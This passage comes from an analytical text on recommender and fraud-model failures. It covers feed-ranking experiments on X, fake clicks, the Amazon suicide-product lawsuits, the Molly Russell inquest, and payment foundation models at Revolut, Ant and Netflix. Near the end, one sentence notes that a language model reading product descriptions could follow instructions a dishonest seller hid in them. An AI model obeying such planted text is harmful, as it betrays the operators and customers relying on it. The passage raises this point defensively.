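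Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment on X itself in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned US users to the ranked feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, the results at the end were:

| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed |
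|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching to the ranked feed moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policies and current events. It didn't significantly affect party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. The experiment therefore shows a moderate change in opinions but not a push towards extremism.

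Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following afterwards. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. This is direct evidence of a feedback loop in real users' data. It also conflicts with the assumption in *Performative Prediction* that a model always produces the same data, since the posts in a chronological feed depend on which feed the person used before.

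This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones. Most participants had presumably used ranked feeds for years and already followed the accounts they had found there. But only 24% of participants in the X experiment had started on the chronological feed, and because they had chosen it themselves, they may simply have reacted differently from other users.

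Some rankings do affect polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how they felt about the other party. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warns against generalising from the size of the effect, because the experiment ran during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term effects.

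Unlike that experiment and Liu and colleagues' study, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) let participants' activity continually update the rankings they saw. In its experiments with hundreds of people, rewarding engagement and personalisation amplified extremism and polarisation. The experiments show that a complete feedback loop can have this effect on people as well as in simulations, although a small experimental ranking is much simpler than a commercial feed.

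### Fake engagement and AI-generated content

Outsiders can also change a recommender's data. Suppose an article has a true click rate of 2% and has had 20 clicks from 1,000 showings. Someone pays for 200 fake views, each with a click. The recommender's estimate of the click rate jumps to 18%, and the article ranks above articles with a true rate of 10%. The loop eventually corrects this, because real readers now see the article and mostly ignore it. After about 1,250 more real showings, the estimate falls to 10%.

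Attacking a competitor's article can take less effort and have a longer-lasting effect. If ten fake accounts see a new article and don't click, its estimated click rate starts at 0%, and a ranker without exploration never shows it again. The attacker doesn't have to fake any clicks, and an account that ignores one article looks ordinary.

The TikTok audit suggests that fake accounts can be hard to detect. Pecher and colleagues' 68 accounts watched, liked and bookmarked videos for up to 16 days, and TikTok didn't ban any of them. They were probably harder to spot than a typical click farm's accounts, because they behaved like people with ordinary interests and weren't all promoting the same video.

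AI-generated content can distort the data even if every click is real, because AI tools make new items easy to produce. Suppose a platform reserves 100,000 showings a day for trying out new videos. With 1,000 new videos a day, each gets 100 showings, and a good video with a 10% click rate will almost certainly get some clicks. If AI tools raise the number to 10,000, each gets only ten showings, and the good video has a 35% chance of getting no clicks, as happened to article B.

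Producers who upload in bulk also benefit from luck. If someone uploads 1,000 poor videos with a true click rate of 2% and each gets ten showings, about 16 of them will get two or more clicks and appear to have a click rate of at least 20%. The platform will promote those 16 until viewers have ignored them often enough, and by then the producer can have uploaded another 1,000. Content features may not help much, because a generated video can closely match the description of a popular one. A platform could slow this down by limiting the number of trial showings for each producer, but a producer with many fake accounts could get around the limit.

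## What a recommender's objective leaves out

A recommender can do harm even with current data and accurate predictions, because the score it ranks by may not include that harm. Many large feeds, including X's, rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted user actions.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) based its ranking on ten types of engagement. These included retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

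A fact about a user or a post affects this score only if it changes the probability of one of the actions. The sum has no term for whether the user regretted the time they spent, whether a video made them feel worse, or how a post affected other people.

Suppose a recommender gives a like a weight of 1 and scores post A at 0.30 and post B at 0.28. Post A seriously harms one viewer in 10,000, and post B harms nobody. If that harm is as bad as losing $c$ likes, the real value of showing A is $0.30 - 0.0001c$, which is below 0.28 whenever $c$ is more than 200. So B should rank first unless seriously harming someone is no worse than losing 200 likes. The recommender will still rank A first, however accurate its probabilities are, because its score doesn't include the harm.

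A recommender can do more harm when it has more information about its users. Suppose people with depression watch 40% of bleak videos to the end, and other people watch 10%. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it shows few bleak videos to anyone. Once it can infer depression from viewing history, it predicts better and sends the bleak videos to the people they are most likely to hurt. X's score subtracts points for blocks and reports, but someone absorbed in these videos may never block or report one.

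The usual tests on held-out data don't reveal this problem. Said, Pera and Ekstrand argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that a model scores well on such tests by finding what the user found anyway, rather than something better. If a depressed viewer watched bleak videos, a model that recommends those videos does well on the test.

### Products that people buy together

An online shop can choose related products by counting how often two products appear in the same basket. Suppose it has records of $N$ = 10 million baskets, and products A and B each appear in 1,000 of them. If people bought the two products independently, the expected number of baskets with both would be

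$$\frac{n_A \, n_B}{N} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.1$$

If 50 baskets contain both A and B, the pair is 500 times as common as chance would make it, a ratio called lift. Two such products would appear together in three or more baskets by chance in only about one case in 6,500, so 50 baskets is not a coincidence. Someone who buys A has a 5% chance of also buying B, compared with 0.01% for shoppers in general, so recommending B on A's page is a good prediction.

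A and B might be parts for the same model railway, or things that a person planning to hurt themselves or someone else would want. The lift is 500 in both cases because the counts are the same.

Rare products with a narrow shared purpose can easily have a higher lift than popular ones:

| | Baskets with each product | Expected together by chance | Actually together | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare products | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 500 |
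| Two bestsellers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 |

A shop that ranks pairs by lift will put the rare pair first. Its staff have probably never looked at that pair, because 50 joint purchases in 10 million baskets are too few to stand out in a sales report. Once the shop displays the two products together, more people may buy both, which raises the count through the feedback loop described in the previous section.

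Ten thousand rare products form about 50 million pairs, too many to check by hand. Staff could instead check the products one at a time and keep dangerous ones out of the recommendations. They would need to know what each product can do, which basket counts don't show.

### Lawsuits against Amazon

Families in the United States allege that Amazon's shop made recommendations of this kind. The Independent's *Amazon can be sued over suicides linked to chemical* reports that 28 families have sued the company after relatives bought a product from outside vendors on its site and died by suicide. The families say Amazon knew about the product's link to suicide for years but still sold it without restrictions, alongside others that could assist in suicide. They also claim that Amazon's "frequently bought together" feature grouped such products, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA Supreme Court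 rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed*.

On 19 February 2026, all nine justices of the Washington Supreme Court allowed negligence claims by four of the families to go ahead. They ruled that Amazon owes its customers reasonable care, and that a jury should decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of failing to provide it. Justice Steven González wrote separately that he saw no difference between marketing the products together online and placing them together on a shelf. He wrote that a jury could find that Amazon acted recklessly or intentionally if the families prove their allegations.

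A federal judge had dismissed a similar case brought by two other families. On 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), but expressed no view on whether the claims would succeed. The court addressed the sale of the product and the lack of warnings, but did not discuss recommendations.

At this stage of a case, American courts assume the allegations are true and decide only whether they would justify a trial. Neither ruling establishes that Amazon is liable or that its recommendations contributed to a death. Amazon disagrees with the state ruling, and says that customers' safety is a top priority and that people can misuse the product, as they can many others. It has restricted sales of the product since 2022.

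Amazon argued, among other things, that it didn't know the buyers were likely to use the product for suicide. In a brief on this point, the privacy group EPIC argued that Amazon collects so much data on its customers that it has greater insight into how they are likely to use products. EPIC summarises the brief in *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026).

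Basket counts alone wouldn't reveal that, but searches and reviews might. The families in the federal case also allege that Amazon had known since at least 2018 that teenagers were buying the product for this purpose. If so, people at the company knew this, but a recommender that ranks by purchases couldn't use the information unless someone changed the system.

### The death of Molly Russell

A British coroner's findings about social media go further than the American rulings because he had heard evidence. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. The inquest concluded in September 2022 that she had died by self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". The coroner, Walker, set out his reasons and concerns in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*.

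Walker found that Molly had subscribed to a number of sites, but that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to binges of images, videos and text, some of which she hadn't requested. Some romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged young people from talking to those who might have helped. He concluded that the material she viewed had probably affected her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

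Second-hand accounts sometimes differ from these findings. Wilkins (2022) writes in *UK Coroner orders major online platform* that the platform encouraged Molly to approach celebrities for help, but the coroner reported only that she turned to them.

An inquest establishes how someone died and doesn't decide whether a company is legally liable, and this one didn't measure how well the recommenders predicted Molly's behaviour. But a system that learns that a user looks at such content and then offers more of it is doing what an engagement-based score rewards.

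David Babbs, who writes for the British campaign group Clean Up the Internet, says that the companies resisted disclosing what Molly had seen and had avoided disclosure in some earlier inquests. So the small number of documented cases doesn't show that such cases are rare.

American families have made similar claims, which remain allegations. Law360's *Parents Sue Meta, TikTok, Others Over Children's Suicides* reports a Delaware case in which the parents of four children accuse Meta, Google, TikTok and others of pushing features that promoted self-harm. The parents also say the children died long after the companies told Congress they had fixed the danger (Stan, 2026, *Four families say their children died*).

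In July 2026, a Florida teenager withdrew a mental-health case against Meta five days before it was due to go to trial in Los Angeles as a bellwether, or test case for many similar ones, according to Law360's *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*. The withdrawal doesn't show whether the claims were true.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking serves ordinary users badly, which single cases can't show. They studied 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter.

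The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

| | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
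| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. The effect (−0.18) is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the chronological feed would be rated higher than one from the ranked feed about 55% of the time. Still, in Twitter's own experiments, the ranked feed had increased the time people spent on the site. Anyone who looked only at time spent would have missed that users liked the ranked feed's political tweets less.

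The sample was younger than Twitter's users in general and contained more Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey). The study also compared the feeds at only one point in time. Gauthier and colleagues found on X that a chronological feed already contains some of the ranking's effects, so the differences in the table may be smaller than the ranking's full effect.

More recent research on X suggests a possible reason for the mismatch. A study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026 found that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they find agreeable, according to Stanford University (2026). 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that X served more of this provocative content to people who said they were Democrats, although it isn't clear why.

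The weights can turn such disagreement into a high rank. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, as before. A post that the user agrees with has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A post that infuriates the user has a 1% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.51. Lowering the weight of replies would help here, but it would also push down posts that start friendly conversations, because the score counts grateful and furious replies the same way.

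### Problems with asking users

Surveys have problems too. Milli and colleagues asked each participant about some twenty tweets and couldn't rule out that people got tired of answering. Outside a study, few users answer surveys. If a platform asks a question on one in every 10,000 posts it shows, a user who sees 200 posts a day gets a question every 50 days. The platform would have to predict almost all of that user's answers from their behaviour and other people's answers.

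People can sincerely want things that are bad for them or for others. A depressed teenager may say that bleak videos are the only ones that feel true. A recommender that ranks by stated preferences would keep recommending those videos, just as one that ranks by engagement would.

Milli and colleagues found a milder version of this in politics. They took each participant's roughly twenty tweets and picked the ten the participant had most wanted to see. This selection contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranked feed, but almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Participants saw less hostility towards their own side and about as much towards the other.

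That may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Twitter had selected about half of them for engagement, so the pool may have included few polite tweets from political opponents. Asking users what they want doesn't always narrow their feeds, though. Milli and colleagues cite research by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

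Engagement data provides real information about what users want. Study participants slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets overall, and a platform can collect clicks and watch times from every user without asking. It makes sense to keep using this data while adding information about what it doesn't capture.

### Adding to the objective

A platform can extend the score with terms for what users say and for harmful content:

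$$\text{score}'(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,i) + \lambda \, P(\text{wants more} \mid u,i) - \mu \, P(\text{harmful} \mid i)$$

The sum is the existing score, and someone has to choose the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$, because no click data can determine how many likes a serious harm is worth. Suppose the weight of a reply is still 10, and the probability that the user will say they want more posts like this one is 10% for the infuriating post and 60% for the agreeable post. The agreeable post ranks first if $\lambda$ is above 0.62, because $0.20 + 0.6\lambda$ then exceeds $0.51 + 0.1\lambda$.

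Milli and colleagues mention two other approaches. One, from earlier work by Milli, counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with users' stated preferences and helps predict them. In the other, Agarwal and colleagues use when people return to a platform as a sign of whether it gave them something they valued. Using return times seems better than counting clicks, but people also return to things they wish they could stop using.

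The objective's term for harmful content requires a classifier, which makes the errors described earlier for fraud. Suppose 100 of a million posts promote self-harm, and a filter removes 90% of these and 0.5% of the others. It takes down 90 harmful posts and about 5,000 harmless ones. Some of the harmless posts are probably from people describing their recovery or asking for help, since such posts use many of the same words as the harmful ones.

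The filter removed 90% of the harmful posts, but ten remain. If the platform showed posts at random, a user who sees 200 a day would have about one chance in 500 of seeing any of the ten. But a recommender that has learned that a user watches such posts may show that user all ten. If the user would have watched only ten harmful posts that day without the filter, the filter hasn't protected them. A platform could reduce this risk by limiting how many posts on one theme a user sees in a row. This would also address the binges that Walker described, and the platform wouldn't need to classify each post as harmful or harmless.

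### Tests of other rankings

Changing the ranking can reduce some of these effects without making a feed less enjoyable. A two-month experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026) compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third feed ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive discussions more likely. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

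The researchers had redesigned the feed to show fewer toxic posts, and as expected, it reduced people's exposure to toxic content. People also continued to enjoy the platform, which is more informative because it suggests that they didn't miss the posts the feed had moved down.

Science Media Centre Spain reports that the browser-extension experiment on X, described in the previous section, lasted ten days and involved 1,256 volunteers. Volunteers became more polarised when they saw more hostile and anti-democratic content, and less polarised when they saw less of it.

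Meta helped carry out and fund the Facebook and Instagram research that found no such effect. The source of the money might help explain the different results, but so might the design. Replacing a whole ranked feed with a chronological one changes many kinds of content at once, while the extension targeted the content most likely to make people dislike the other side.

Milli and colleagues tried a similar adjustment on their collected tweets. They ranked the tweets by each participant's stated preference and broke ties by putting those without political hostility first. This greatly reduced hostile content compared with both original feeds, and it didn't increase exposure to the reader's own side. They made the comparison after the fact, with about twenty tweets per person, so the idea is promising but hasn't been tested as a product.

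All these experiments concern politics, and they measure averages over hundreds of people or more. An intervention that improves the average feed might do nothing for a depressed teenager whose feed is unlike anyone else's. An experiment with 1,256 people also couldn't detect a change in a harm that affects one user in 10,000, because the expected number of cases is 0.13.

The most direct way to check whether platforms recommend self-harm content to teenagers is to create teenage accounts and see what appears. Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) did this on Instagram and TikTok a few weeks before new British child-safety rules took effect in July 2025. It found that both platforms recommended harmful suicide, self-harm and depression content to these accounts on a large scale. The foundation campaigns for stricter regulation, and test accounts may not behave like real teenagers.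 Because the tests predate the new rules, they also can't show whether the rules have helped.

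## Whether broader models fail less

A fraud classifier that fails because its training log covers too few situations might do better with a much broader log. Payment companies and video services have recently built foundation models from billions of payments or viewings. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to several tasks. When adapted to fraud detection, it has broader data than an ordinary classifier but the same narrow objective, since it still outputs only a fraud score.

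Tests on later periods, new merchants and unseen items can help show whether broader training prevents failures. Better results on payments like those in the training data wouldn't show this. It also helps to compare a pretrained model with the same model trained from scratch on one task, because an improvement may come from a better design rather than broader data.

### How payments and viewing histories become tokens

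*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the financial company Revolut pretrained on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries. The events include payments, trades and taps in the app. Software converts each event into tokens, the units the model processes, with one token for each field's name and one or more for its value. A €180 payment to an electronics shop might become "amount: 90th percentile", "merchant type: electronics", "direction: out" and the time.

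Percentile groups preserve the order of amounts, which ordinary text tokens can lose by splitting a number into pieces. But all amounts in the top group get the same token. If that group starts at €5,000, the model can't distinguish a payment of €6,000 from one of €600,000.

Pretraining doesn't require fraud labels. The software hides some of the tokens, and sometimes a whole event, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. If $M$ is the set of hidden tokens, the loss is essentially

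$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\ln P_\theta(x_j \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

A model with a low loss has learned patterns such as which customers buy a train ticket every weekday. Visa's model learns from a different prediction, the details of each cardholder's next payment, according to *CADENCE* (2026). Visa's own paper, *TREASURE* (2025), says the model also uses signals from the payment network, such as the codes banks give when they decline a payment.

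Engineers then adapt the model with fraud labels. They can leave it unchanged and train a simple classifier on its output, or they can adjust it slightly with a method called LoRA. LoRA keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,024 rows and columns, it contains about a million numbers. With LoRA, engineers train only the 16,384 numbers in a 1,024 × 8 matrix $B$ and an 8 × 1,024 matrix $A$. In Revolut's fraud tests, LoRA raised precision by 24% to 31% and recall by 13% to 27% compared with leaving the model unchanged.

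Recommenders can treat a viewing history the same way, with tokens for the title, the time and the device. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker that instead gives the history to a language model as text. An added output layer then scores every title in the catalogue.

### Payment models in use

The figures below come from the companies that built the models, and no outside group appears to have checked them.

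Stripe says its foundation model raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". Card testing means trying stolen cards to see which ones work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* gives the rates as 59% before and 97% after, so the share of missed attacks fell from 41% to 3%. A detection rate means little without a false-positive rate, since a system that blocked every payment would detect every attack. Card testing also leaves a trail of related attempts, so wider context should help a lot with this type of fraud.

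Visa reports in *TransactionGPT* (2025) that another of its models was significantly better than a production model at detecting anomalous payments. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Brazilian bank Nubank uses for all its customers in one market. On a different task from fraud detection, predicting credit defaults, it improved the AUC by 1.25% (for example, from 0.800 to 0.810).

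*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed live test. The payment company Ant International randomly assigned payments to its new foundation model or to one of two existing models. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored card payments, so their decisions couldn't hide any outcomes. For the next ten weeks, they decided which 0.5% of payments to act on.

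| | Fraud found in the riskiest 0.5% of payments | Chargeback rate compared with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, periodically retrained | 7.4% | – |
| Earlier neural network | 16.5% | −12.5% |
| Foundation model | 29.8% | −26.1% |

The foundation model found four times as much fraud as the trees, but it still missed 70% of the fraud. The trees missed 93%, so missed fraud fell by about 24%, which is consistent with the fall in chargebacks. Han and colleagues emphasise a larger reduction, 37.88%, in the overall loss rate across several payment businesses combined. The 26.1% in the table is safer evidence because it is adjusted for differences in the dates of the payments assigned to each model.

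The test used new data, and the trees weren't simply out of date. But the foundation model also used payment histories and links between users, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Chargeback records ended on 25 October, only 11 days after the last payments. Because assignment was random, late disputes affect all three models, but the result could change if one model's missed frauds take longer to be discovered.

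### How much of the gain comes from pretraining

Pretraining improved Revolut's fraud detection, but most of the gain in recall seems to come from the new model's design and more detailed inputs. The medium-sized pretrained model had 66% higher recall and 12% higher precision than the company's task-specific model. Compared with the same design trained only on the fraud task, its recall was 17% higher and its precision 8% higher. Dividing 1.66 by 1.17 gives 1.42, so the new design would have raised recall by about 42% without pretraining. If the old model caught 40% of fraud, for example, the new design alone would catch about 57%, and pretraining would raise that to about 66%.

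Han and colleagues tested their pretrained model on a business whose payment histories they had left out of pretraining. It scored 34.5% higher on an unnamed business metric than a model of the same design trained from scratch. They also pretrained a model on one set of merchants and adapted it to another. The table shows the share of fraud this model found in the riskiest 0.5% of payments at a mixed group of merchants, including travel companies and online shops.

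| Pretraining data | With 10% of the fraud labels | With 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| The same merchants | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| A global online marketplace only | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| Both | 7.2% | 9.1% |

Every kind of pretraining worked better than no pretraining, so some of what the model learned at the marketplace was useful elsewhere. The exact ranking is less reliable. The marketplace model's result fell from 8.7% to 6.9% with more labels, even though more labels shouldn't make a model worse, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

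Pretraining had its largest effect at AlipayHK, a Hong Kong business with only 732 fraudulent payments in its training data. The pretrained model found 28% of fraud using a tenth of the labels, while a model trained from scratch on all the labels found 10%. AlipayHK's payment histories contained 126 events on average, whereas 77% of payments at the mixed group of merchants had no history. Even if a broad model is trained on the spending of millions of other people, it cannot compare a customer's first payment with that customer's past behaviour.

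Broad pretraining can also miss the information that matters most for a task. On money laundering, Revolut's foundation model scored 47.1% lower than the company's specialised model on a measure that combines precision and recall but favours precision. The specialised model used connections between customers, while the foundation model processed each customer's history separately. The foundation model was tested without LoRA, which might have reduced the gap, but training on more individual histories wouldn't add information about who sends money to whom.

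### New titles and recent tastes

Broad data can help with cold start, because a new film has a description before anyone has watched it. *GenPage* (2026) describes a Netflix model that combines a learned vector for each title with one based on its synopsis, cast and video. During training, the software occasionally replaces a title's token with a generic one, so the model also learns to recommend titles from content alone. A new title therefore starts with a useful vector instead of zeros.

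*GenZ* (2025) estimates how much such content can help, using a hybrid model that predicts a film's vector from semantic features. The predicted vector's similarity to the one learned from full ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for a weaker prediction, where 1 means the same direction. Adding about 2,000 user ratings would have produced the same improvement. But the films come from the Netflix Prize, a competition that began in 2006, so a pretrained language model's training data may include text about them and their audiences. That would be impossible for a film released today.

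Larger models don't automatically give new items more exposure. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two versions of a model that generates recommendations for the Chinese video app Kuaishou. When the new version handled all the traffic in a test group, comments rose by 29% in the main app and 17% in the lighter app, but views of new videos with little recorded behaviour fell by 45% and 37% respectively. Cold start can therefore get worse while engagement improves. The comparison doesn't show that a narrow model would have done better, because both versions were large generative models.

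A broad recommender also goes out of date. Netflix trains its language model on general Netflix data, then updates it more often on recent ranking data. Li and colleagues found that this second phase improved ranking quality by 35% to 50% over a fresh general model, and by about 80% once the general model was two weeks old. If the final ranker's quality stayed the same, the general model must have lost between 17% and 25% of its ranking quality in those two weeks, so general knowledge about films didn't replace information about what people had started watching.

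The live results for recommenders are mixed. Netflix tested its language-model ranker on about 10% of traffic for four weeks, against a ranker that engineers had refined for years. Netflix's core metric rose by 0.006%, which is statistically significant at its scale but small, equal to a gain of 6,000 on a metric of 100 million. The new ranker used about 40 times fewer labelled examples in the second phase of training, but that figure excludes the first phase's data, so it doesn't mean that the whole system learned from less data.

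At Kuaishou, the first version of the generative model performed about as well as the older system of several specialised stages. The company treats a 0.1% change in time spent in its main app as significant. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports a rise of only 0.01% with the generative model alone, and 0.54% when a separate reward model chose among the generated recommendations.

### Language models as recommenders and fraud judges

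Li and colleagues report that off-the-shelf language models make poor recommenders for Netflix because they recommend globally popular titles too often, offer limited personalisation and invent titles that aren't in the catalogue. The added output layer eliminated the invented titles because it can score only items in the catalogue. Starting from a language model already trained on Netflix data, rather than an off-the-shelf one, improved ranking quality by 10% to 20%.

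There is less evidence on language models as fraud judges. Agentic Commerce Bench tested one that caught 26% of frauds and wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest cases. The cases were unlike card payments, but these rates show how demanding the job is. If a judge with the same rates checked a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, it would flag 260 frauds and about 133,000 honest payments, so only about one alert in 500 would be right.

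Adding general language ability to a payment model doesn't seem to help much either. When Ostroukhov and colleagues used a pretrained language model to process the text in Revolut's payment data, precision in fraud detection rose by 3.8% and recall fell by 0.7%. The text improved credit scoring much more, so it may contain little information about fraud.

Language models are also expensive to run on every payment. Li and colleagues say the cost is roughly proportional to the model's size times the length of its input. Braithwaite and colleagues found that a payment history written in special tokens is about a quarter as long as it is in text. By Li and colleagues' rule, a 10-billion-parameter language model reading text would cost about 4,000 times as much per history as a 10-million-parameter payment model reading special tokens. Netflix cut its costs by about two thirds by shortening each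 user's input from roughly 5,000 tokens to 1,700.

High costs can still be worthwhile. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day test in part of Kuaishou's local-services section, where a recommender that generates reasoning steps returned more than five times its computing cost. A shop can also prepare some recommendations in advance, while a card payment needs an immediate decision.

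Payment foundation models can be fast enough to score payments within a system's time limit. Ant's model has about 7 billion parameters but uses only 1.7 billion for each task. It scores a payment in 47 milliseconds on average, and the limit for the whole process, including retrieving the payment history, is 250 milliseconds.

### When a narrow model is the better choice

A small classifier with a few dozen inputs takes little compute to retrain, and engineers can test how its score changes as they vary each input. A tree-based classifier can run without the specialised chips that large models usually need. It also can't do anything except return a score. A language model that reads product descriptions might follow instructions that a dishonest seller has hidden in them, which can't happen with a decision tree that checks the amount and the merchant type.

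Separate models also limit how far a change can spread. In Revolut's tests, adding a language model improved credit scoring by 16% on one measure but made product recommendations 6.4% worse. A bank with a separate model for each task could add the language model for credit scoring alone. If every task depends on the same pretrained model, engineers have to retest all the tasks after an update.

On some tasks, extra size brings little benefit. Revolut's largest model was 100 times the size of its smallest but was hardly better at predicting which subscription payments would repeat. The smallest model was slightly worse than the company's existing model at predicting which customers would be profitable. On the Elliptic Bitcoin data, where a random forest had beaten graph networks, Han and colleagues added a pretrained graph model to a model that used no graph information. The area under the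 precision-recall curve rose from 0.658 to 0.660, far less than the variation between runs.

The cost of maintaining many narrow models is a good reason to combine some of them. Sanjabi and Firooz (2025) note in *360Brew* that ranking systems can contain thousands of predictive models, and they propose a single large model for LinkedIn. Meta (2025) trains one very large model for advertising and transfers what it has learned to smaller models. The smaller models can benefit from broad data, but engineers still have to check whether the large model's errors carry over.

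### Late labels, adapting criminals and the choice of objective

Pretraining can reduce the number of fraud labels a model needs, but it doesn't make the labels arrive sooner. Suppose a new type of fraud causes ten cases a day and each label takes 60 days to arrive. A classifier that needs 730 labelled cases can learn the pattern after 133 days. A pretrained model that needs only 73 can learn it after about 67 days. Learning it sooner could prevent a lot of fraud, but neither model has any labels for the new fraud during the first 60 days.

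Broader histories can make some evasion easier to detect. Han and colleagues describe a payer who changed cards after a refusal but kept the same device and internet address. After another refusal, the payer changed both the card and the device but kept the address, and the third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first. A model that links payments by device could connect the first two attempts, while a model that uses only the card would treat them as unrelated.

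Criminals can respond by building up ordinary activity on an account before misusing it, so that its history looks normal. Han and colleagues call this account nurturing. They show that their model represents it differently from rapid evasion, but not how often the model catches it in time. They also publish only a combined result for the ten weeks in which the model made decisions. Readers might be able to tell from weekly results whether the model's advantage shrank as criminals adapted. In an authorised scam, the customer's history is genuine, so a model that has learned it in great detail may rate the payment as even safer.

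Engineers have to choose a recommender's objective however broad its training data is. In one Kuaishou experiment, engineers trained the same recommender with two rewards. A reward based mainly on watch time raised comments in the main app by 0.9%, while a reward model that combined several goals raised them by 15.5%. Time spent in the app rose by about 0.3% in both cases. Netflix gives more weight to viewing that its reward models associate with members returning to the service.

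## Limiting the damage in deployment

A fraud classifier or recommender will eventually handle some cases badly, and the operator may not find out for weeks. The harm it does in the meantime depends largely on how much the operator lets it do unchecked.

### Stating what the model was tested on

An operator can start by writing down the payments, places and users for which it has tested the model. A bank might record that it has tested its fraud classifier on online card payments of up to €2,000 in Belgium by customers with at least three months of history, and include the recall and false-positive rate on payments made after the training period. Software can then check each payment against this record, so that the bank doesn't automatically approve or block a €5,000 payment using a score that nobody has tested at that amount. A video service might record that it has tested its recommender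 only on adults.

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, recommends that model development begin with a clear statement of purpose. It also recommends that a bank consider further analysis before extending a model to a new use.

A statement of this kind helps when the training data are too narrow. It does little against a new type of fraud, because fraudsters can stay within every limit. It also misses payments that combine ordinary values in an unfamiliar way.

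### Trying out a new model

A bank can run a new model silently, letting it score live payments while the old one still makes the decisions. Ant International did this for eight weeks before its foundation model took any action. Silent running can expose faults that don't appear in tests on logged data, such as a missing input that the live software replaces with zero. It also shows how many payments the new model would refuse.

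But the comparison only includes outcomes for payments the old model approved. Suppose the two models disagree on 1,000 payments. The old model approves 400 that the new one would decline, and declines 600 that the new one would approve. Disputes will eventually show which of the 400 were fraudulent, but nobody learns the outcome of the 600. To check the new model's extra approvals, the bank would have to release some declined payments at random. The comparison also can't show how criminals will adapt to the new model, because they have no reason to until it starts refusing payments.

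Silent running is less useful for a recommender, because users can't click on a list they never see. The company has to show the new ranking to a small group. If it picks 1% of a million users, a fault reaches at most 10,000 people directly. A group that size is too small to reveal very rare harms.

### Limits on automatic actions

A cap on automatic refusals limits the damage when honest customers suddenly change their habits. In the lockdown example, the bank flagged 2,050 power-tool purchases per million payments, up from 250, and nearly all of them were honest. If the bank had capped automatic refusals in that category at 500 per million payments, the other 1,550 purchases would have gone to a different check.

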